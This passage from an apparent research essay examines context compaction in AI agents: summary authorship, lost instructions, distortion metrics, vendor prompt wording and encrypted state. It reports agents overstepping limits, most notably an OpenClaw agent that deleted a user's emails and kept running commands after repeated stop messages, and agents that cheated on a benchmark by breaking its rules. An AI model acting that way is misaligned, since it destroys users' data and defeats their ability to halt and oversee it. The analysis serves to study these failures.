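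Min and Chen then examined 35 failed runs, leaving out nine from a task with a faulty reference solution. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, and three more contradicted tool results.

In one of these tasks, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with movie titles "as per their request", so the agent had to find out which titles Leslie wanted. After a compaction, the summary contained the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message", which left out her request and suggested sending the whole list. The agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones Leslie had not asked for, even though the user's original instruction was still in its context. The agent and the summarizer were the same model, which did not prevent the mistake and may have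 made the to-do look like a natural reading of the instruction.

The count of 29 does not prove that the entries caused the failures, because agents presumably follow their to-do lists in successful runs too. In addition, nine of the 35 failures came from variants of a single task. Min and Chen ran a better test by deleting unsupported entries and changing nothing else. The share of tasks the agent solved in all three of its runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across two benchmarks and two agent models. Average accuracy rose in three of the four settings and fell by one point in the other.

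A separate checking model, Jev, decided which entries to delete. Min and Chen also had the summarizing model judge its own entries. That worked slightly better than Jev in one setting, but in the other three it did worse than leaving the summaries unedited. When they repeated the same requests, the summarizing model's verdicts changed for about 8.6 per cent of entries and Jev's for about 2.1 per cent. Jev is a specialised model that returns probabilities instead of text, so its advantage may not come from being separate from the summarizing model.

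This filter would probably remove "Next: release the fix" from the payment agent's summary. It might not help with "Dana approved the release", which has a source but leaves out her condition about the backup. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, describe a check that could catch the omission. During training, a separate model checks each update to an agent's memory against the old memory and the new material for lost, distorted or invented information. This training led to 40 per cent fewer omissions and 50 per cent less invented content than the best rival method for each kind of error.

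### Measuring whether behaviour survives

One way to judge a summary is to ask whether the agent acts as it would have with its full history. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, turn this into a number that they can use in training. Let $h$ be the full history, $\tilde{h}$ the compacted context, and $s_j$ everything the agent has written and observed between the compaction and token $j$. If $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next token, the distortion is

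$$D = \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}, s_j)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s_j)\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}.$$

A distortion of zero means that compaction has not changed the agent's probabilities at any step.

Suppose the payment agent must either check the backup or release the fix. With its full history, it would check the backup with 90 per cent probability and release the fix with 10 per cent. If the summary omits Dana's condition, those probabilities might become 5 and 95 per cent, a distortion of about 2.0 for this choice. If the summary includes the condition, they might be 85 and 15 per cent, a distortion of about 0.01.

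Jiang and colleagues use the measure in two ways. They reward the model for writing summaries that cause little distortion, and they train it, when it has only the summary, towards the choices it would make with the full history. They tested this on a 4-billion-parameter model, with these scores:

| Training added to the task reward | BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
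| None | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Writing summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Acting on summaries | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Both | 62.8% | 51.1% |

Training the writer alone did little, so a summary's value evidently depends partly on its reader. This complicates comparisons between authors, because an agent used to reading its own model's summaries might do worse with equally accurate ones from an outside writer just because they are less familiar.

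The measure can be applied to a summary by any author, but it measures faithfulness to the agent rather than to the facts. If the agent had overlooked Dana's condition and was about to release the fix, a summary that led it to release the fix would have almost no distortion. A summary from an outside summarizer that restored the condition would have high distortion, although Dana would prefer it. Low distortion is therefore better evidence of continuity than of trustworthiness. The measure also covers only behaviour, whereas preservationism is about whether a belief keeps its justification.

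### Summaries that lead back to their sources

An agent depends less on whoever wrote a summary if it can check the summary. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, using lessons agents had drawn from earlier tasks. Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to an explanation of why the earlier run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that run. A second group of agents received the same lessons without the links.

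Across eight sets of tasks, agents with the links scored 90.2 on average and those without scored 87.0. Lessons also did less harm to agents with the links, which failed 4.5 per cent of the tasks they usually solved without lessons, compared with 6.5 per cent for agents without the links. The prompt encouraged agents with the links to look up doubtful lessons, so the difference reflects that encouragement as well as the links.

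Wrong lessons were a problem for all the memory systems that Lee and colleagues compared. They examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without lessons. A judge model attributed 52 per cent of these failures to a lesson that the agent had followed. One lesson, for a simulated household, was that a task ends once an object is beside a lit lamp, although the run it came from contradicted this.

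In the three simulated text worlds, agents with links opened an earlier record in only 22 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 44 per cent on hard ones. Their lead over the other agents was largest when an attempt had failed and they looked for a specific fact. The payment agent might not encounter a failure that prompts it to look until after the release, because a missing backup causes no trouble until someone needs it.

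*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one model can use notes that another wrote. In the paper's system, SOMEM, a model organizes long conversations into linked documents, and each statement points to the original messages. Three models each wrote a set of documents, then answered 1,540 questions from their own set and from the other two.

| Notes written by | Read by GPT-5.6 Luna | Read by Gemini 3 Flash | Read by DeepSeek V4 Flash |
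|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.3% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.0% | 91.2% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.0% | 92.9% | 92.7% |

The models averaged 92.1 per cent with their own notes and 92.7 per cent with other models' notes. Each model counts equally as writer and reader in both averages, so differences in general skill cancel out. The gap is about nine questions, which is well within chance, so there is no sign that models read their own notes better.

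But the readers could also open the original messages. When Fu and colleagues took these away from another model, GPT-6 Luna, its accuracy dropped from 89.0 to 80.3 per cent. They did not test the effect of swapping writers without the original messages, which would have been closer to the situation of an agent that has only a summary.

### Why benchmarks may miss the difference

Most of these experiments measure whether the agent finished its task. Salle and colleagues argue that current benchmarks make the task too easy to finish after a compaction, because the goal never changes and the agent's progress is in files it can reread. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Saving the full history to a file did not improve on ordinary summaries.

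The summaries still lost information, but the scores did not reflect this. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its behaviour, the task message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The first summary omitted about one of the three on average, and the tenth about two. The agents wrote these summaries themselves, and the prompt asked for lasting constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.7 rules per summary and Opus 4.6 about 0.5, so even when agents write their own summaries, how well they preserve rules depends heavily on the model. The omissions did not explain when agents started to cheat, because cheating began before the first compaction.

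Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' requirements for what to build, but 37 per cent of their instructions about what to leave alone. Dana's condition, that the release has to wait for a backup, is closer to the second kind. Nothing in the payment code would reveal it, and a benchmark that tested only whether the fix works would give full marks to an agent that ignored her. Who writes the summary could matter more for such conditions than for the bug fixes that most of these experiments counted.

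### Separating authorship from skill

Changing the summarizer usually changes several things at once. Qwen3.5-27B was a different model from the agent's, but it may also have been a better summarizer. Haiku came from a different company than the GPT models, was smaller, and probably lacked their reasoning. The SOMEM comparison and the handoffs match skill more closely, but neither varied what the reader was told about the summary's author. Experiments with short texts suggest that telling a model who wrote a text can affect how much the model trusts it.

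A two-by-two experiment could separate these influences. It would vary who really wrote the summary and who the agent is told wrote it:

| | "You wrote this summary" | "Another model wrote this summary" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote it | $Y_{11}$ | $Y_{12}$ |
| An outside model wrote it | $Y_{21}$ | $Y_{22}$ |

Each $Y$ is the share of runs that succeed. The effects of true and stated authorship are then

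$$E_{\text{true}} = \frac{(Y_{11}+Y_{12})-(Y_{21}+Y_{22})}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{stated}} = \frac{(Y_{11}+Y_{21})-(Y_{12}+Y_{22})}{2}.$$

To hold skill equal, researchers could take two models of similar ability, let each act on half of the tasks, and have both summarize every history from the same text. They could then grade the summaries against the histories and compare only pairs with similar numbers of errors and omissions. Each summary would appear under both labels, "self-written" and "externally written", so its wording could not explain a difference in results between the labels.

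A separate call to the agent's own model would not work as the outside author, because its summaries would be drawn from the same distribution as the agent's, making $E_{\text{true}}$ zero by design. But it would be useful as a third author if it received the history without the private reasoning. The difference between its summaries and the agent's would then show what the reasoning contributes.

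If Barnett is right that one's own notes and other people's give the same kind of reason for belief, $E_{\text{true}}$ should be close to zero once the summaries are equally reliable. $E_{\text{stated}}$ might still be large if the word "you" alone makes models trust a summary more. The label might instead help only when it is true, for example because the agent can then correct for its habit of writing "done" when it means "nearly done". $Y_{11}-Y_{12}$ would then be larger than $Y_{21}-Y_{22}$. None of these results would settle whether the agent that resumes is the one that wrote the summary.

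The experiment should measure more than how many tasks the agent finishes. Researchers could plant the same false line, such as "the backup finished at noon", in every summary and record how often the agent opens the log before acting on that line. They could also include conditions like Dana's that appear only in the conversation.

The experiment would need far more runs than the 200 tasks in the *CompactionRL* comparison. If about half of the runs succeed and all runs are independent, it would need roughly 2,200 runs in each of the four cells to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-percentage-point effect. Using the same tasks in every cell would reduce that number. Detecting a three-point difference between $Y_{11}-Y_{12}$ and $Y_{21}-Y_{22}$ would take about four times as many runs, or about 35,000 in total. Ganz and colleagues ran 58,000 for their study of handoffs, so a well-funded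 group could run even the larger version.

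## How deployed systems tell an agent who wrote its history

Developers writing a compaction prompt must choose whom to address, and therefore how to describe the summary's author. Anthropic and OpenAI use almost the same procedure but describe the author in opposite ways.

### Two prompts for the same job

In May 2026, the default prompt of Anthropic's compaction service began "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above". It then requested a summary to "provide continuity so you can continue to make progress" in a future context. The prompt used "you" for the writer of the history, the writer of the summary and the summary's later reader. This wording fit the service, which offered no way to have a different model write the summary.

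Taken literally, the opening attributes the whole transcript to the agent, but the transcript of the payment repair also contains test output and Dana's messages. If Dana had written "I ran the migration test and it passed", the prompt would give a summarizer a small extra reason to credit the test to the agent. Anthropic presumably didn't mean the sentence literally, and it may cause no such mistakes in practice.

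Anthropic doesn't seem to have considered this wording essential. It suggested a replacement prompt for cases where the model called a tool instead of summarizing, and that prompt refers only to "the transcript", without mentioning who wrote it. Anthropic has since redesigned the service, and its newer overview describes "a summary that Claude writes" but doesn't include the default prompt, so the wording may have changed.

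OpenAI publishes the code of its coding agent, Codex. *Codex Compression (Compaction)*, by the GitHub account sam-saffron-jarvis (2026), reproduces the prompts from the March 2026 code. The model must write a handoff summary "for another LLM that will resume the task". The software then prefaces the summary with text that begins "Another language model started to solve this problem".

In Codex, the same model usually writes the summary with the history in view and then continues the conversation, so the preface is usually wrong to attribute the summary to a predecessor. The preface is accurate when a user switches to a model with a smaller context window that can't fit the history, because the old model writes the summary before the switch. Without such a switch, the payment agent would write its own summary under both companies' designs, but Anthropic's prompt would present it as the agent's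 own notes and Codex's preface would present it as a predecessor's.

The Codex preface also advises the reader to use the summary in its "own analysis" and to "avoid duplicating work". The first piece of advice suits testimony, which a hearer should weigh, but the second could discourage the payment agent from rerunning the migration test, even when that is the only way to check the result.

Under Anthropic's May design, developers send the summary back in the assistant's turn, where the model's own words normally go, while Codex stores it as a user's message. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge code more favourably when it appears in their own turns, so Anthropic's placement might make a model trust the summary more. But Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's models should give a user's message more weight than an assistant's. In a Codex summary,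 "Next: release the fix" could therefore look like an order from Dana.

### How the wording has changed

OpenAI has described the summarizer in at least three ways. The first version, which the developer aibrahim-oai (2025) added in *SUMMARY.md*, called it "a summarization assistant" looking at a conversation between a user and Codex. In September 2025, a code change titled *feat: context compaction* made the software ask the working model itself for a summary. By December, OpenAI was using the handoff wording, which appears in *Context Compaction Research* by the GitHub user badlogic (2025) and in a 2026 Chinese analysis of the code, *OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*.

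These prompts are good evidence of how designers think about authorship, and they suggest that OpenAI had no settled view. They don't show whether the way a prompt describes the history's authorship affects what an agent does. Comparing Codex before and after the wording changed would not isolate its effect, because OpenAI also changed other things over the same months, including which messages are kept after compaction.

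The handoff wording may also serve to improve the summary, even though it misinforms the reader about who wrote it. People often write "done" in notes to themselves but spell out what was done when writing for a colleague. A model that expects a stranger to read its summary might do the same.

Some products describe the model both as an outsider to the conversation and as a participant in it. In badlogic's comparison, the standing instructions of the open-source agent OpenCode introduce the model as an assistant whose task is "summarizing conversations", but the final request is to summarize "our conversation above".

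Summaries may hardly mention an author. In *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a Claude model processes five customer-support tickets, with a compaction whenever the context passes 5,000 tokens. Most entries in the first summary, such as "Marked complete", have no grammatical subject. Only a sentence about looking for help articles on shipping uses "I" ("I searched"), and the second summary drops that sentence when it shortens the passage. This is only one demonstration, but it suggests that the "I" in a summary can disappear after a compaction or two, leaving a list of finished work that doesn't state who did it.

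### Summaries written by someone else

Several products let another model write the summary. The coding agent Amp uses a secondary model for its handoffs, according to badlogic. The user states a goal for the next task, and the model selects what seems relevant to it. If Dana's colleague asked for a handoff about "cleaning up the payment code", the model might omit her condition about the backup. Coder's tool lets users choose a cheaper model for compaction and then makes that choice the default, so a user who once wanted to save money could have an outside summarizer for months without thinking about it.

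Other systems write the summary in advance. An Anthropic guide shows developers how to update a session's memory in the background, so that a summary is ready when the context fills up. This could keep the summary current, since the writer records events soon after they happen. But the process has to keep updating earlier entries, because the facts can change, for example when someone withdraws an approval.

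The UK AI Security Institute explains that its tool can warn an agent before a compaction, so that the agent can save important decisions, discoveries and file locations to its own files. A different model may then write the summary. The payment agent could use the warning to note that it had tested only a small sample, a detail the other model might miss. Afterwards, it could compare its own note with the other model's summary.

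Developers also describe some of these records as messages from the model to itself. Anthropic calls the memory file in its coding agent, Claude Code, "Claude's notes to itself from previous sessions". The software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file into each new conversation. The phrase treats separate sessions as one Claude, though "notes" makes the file sound more like a diary than a memory. In the compaction prompt, "continuity" means that the work can continue. Anthropic can use both terms without taking a view on whether one instance survives as the next.

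When OpenClaw moves an existing session into a new Codex conversation, it quotes earlier summaries as prior context, separate from the current request. This makes the agent less likely to mistake a line such as "Next: release the fix" for something the user has just asked for.

### Which private reasoning survives

Anthropic's rules about private reasoning do make it matter how a summary is produced. On recent Claude models, an agent can lose the reasoning in its latest turns even when the turns themselves stay word for word. Anthropic's overview distinguishes three methods:

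| Method | Who writes the summary | Can recent turns keep their reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Compaction on demand | Claude, on Anthropic's server | Yes, under certain conditions |
| Compaction at a token threshold | Claude, on Anthropic's server | No |
| The developer's own summarizer | Any model the developer chooses | No |

Who writes the summary does not explain this pattern. Claude writes it in both of Anthropic's methods, but only compaction on demand can keep the reasoning from turns that were not summarized. A developer's own summarizer loses that reasoning even if it calls the same Claude model. Every method loses the reasoning in the summarized turns, except for anything the summary repeats.

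The reasons are commercial and security-related. Anthropic wants to prevent distillation, the unauthorized training of a new model on Claude's outputs. Users could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of encrypted reasoning by changing the conversation before it. The server therefore checks that nothing before the block has changed, and replacing old turns with a customer's own summary fails the check. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Two customers with the same agent and summarizer could therefore end up with different amounts of the agent's reasoning.

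Developers can also have good reasons to delete reasoning. Anthropic advises those who remove injected text from a history to remove all the reasoning after it too. If someone had inserted "I checked the backup" into the payment agent's turn, deleting only that sentence could leave later reasoning that relied on it.

### OpenAI's encrypted item

Codex uses its open prompts only with models from other providers. For OpenAI's own models, it sends the history to OpenAI's server, which returns a list of items to replace it, including one that is encrypted. OpenAI's guide describes the encrypted item as carrying forward "key prior state and reasoning", and Bolin writes that it "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the conversation.

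"Latent" here could mean "hidden". But in machine learning it often refers to the numbers inside a model, which would suggest that the item stores something other than words. Encryption doesn't show which meaning is intended, since Anthropic encrypts reasoning that Claude could print as text.

Outside analysts think the encrypted item probably contains an ordinary summary. Vaughan (2026), in *Context Compaction Showdown*, reports evidence that the server uses prompts very similar to the open ones and adds a handoff message when it decrypts the item. AI Tech Publishing's *How Codex CLI Compresses Context* describes the same process and infers that the server encrypts a plain-text summary. OpenAI has not confirmed this in its guide or in Bolin's article, and it could change the format without outsiders noticing. If the analysts are right, the agent still reads a text summary, and encryption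 only limits who else can read it.

Dana therefore could not check whether the item includes her condition, compare it with the log, or approve it as a witness approves a record. Agent Client Protocol's *Session compaction*, a draft standard for coding agents, accepts this limitation and advises agents to leave out the summary when they have no unencrypted version to show users.

Vaughan's *Addressable Recall Compaction* (2026) describes a method that numbers every tool result and stores it word for word, so that the agent can retrieve it without repeating the action. Proofs for the method show that, in the worst case, exact recovery requires storage that grows in proportion to the history. A small encrypted item therefore can't preserve everything, whether it contains words or numbers.

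### Why a carried internal state would be closer to memory

Suppose a compaction item did store the model's internal states. Let $f(h)$ be the states that the model computes when it processes the history $h$, and let $g$ compress them. With a text summary $T$, the agent resumes after these steps:

$$h \rightarrow f(h) \rightarrow T \rightarrow f(T).$$

With a carried state, the steps would be

$$h \rightarrow f(h) \rightarrow g(f(h)).$$

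An agent with a carried state would not have to put that state into words and then form a new one by reading them. The process would involve no statements, so there would be no author for the agent to believe or doubt. Barnett's detective has to learn what his diary says before he can believe it was Plum. The agent would instead continue from a state that the log itself had helped to produce, which is much closer to the retention that preservationism requires.

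The state could also contain things that nobody had written down, such as the agent's uncertainty about its small sample. It might support the kind of check that Lindsey found in Claude, which compares words with the model's earlier internal activity. Authorship would matter in a way that it doesn't for text, because a model with different weights could write a good summary, but its internal states would normally be useless to the agent. But a separate call with the same weights and history would produce the same states as the agent.

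Such a state would not necessarily be more trustworthy. If the agent had misread the log, the misreading could persist, and Dana would have no sentence to correct. Software might also load another instance's state into the payment agent. The agent would then resemble Larry, who seems to remember Earl's visit to the Sagrada Familia.

### An agent that lost an instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She says she told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox, but according to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered a compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

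The agent began deleting mail. Willison describes a screenshot in which Yue writes "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent keeps running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshot spared recent messages and those on a "keep list", which fits the OECD's account better.

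The case fits what Salle and colleagues found in coding sessions, where summaries lost instructions about what to leave alone far more often than requests for what to build. But the claim that compaction caused the loss comes from Yue, and the website CoClaw notes that the material it reviewed doesn't independently confirm it. Yue was unsure too. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but said she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages telling it to stop.

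Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports, based on screenshots, that the agent later admitted violating Yue's instruction. The admission doesn't prove that the agent still remembered the instruction, since Yue may have repeated it, or the agent may have found it in a saved history or just agreed with her.

The case is also weak evidence about authorship, because the reports don't establish which model wrote the summary, and OpenClaw lets users choose a separate model for compaction. A different rule about what to keep might have helped, whichever model wrote the summary. Codex's open method keeps up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages word for word. Yue's instruction was a short message, while the emails presumably reached the agent as tool results, so this rule would probably have kept the instruction, and it would probably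 keep Dana's condition too.

Even the exact compaction prompt from Yue's session would show only whom OpenClaw's developers meant to address. To find out whether its wording contributed to the loss, someone would have to compact the same inbox session many times under different prompts and count how often her instruction survived. They would also have to keep the summary fixed and change only the author label to find out whether the stated author affected the agent's trust.
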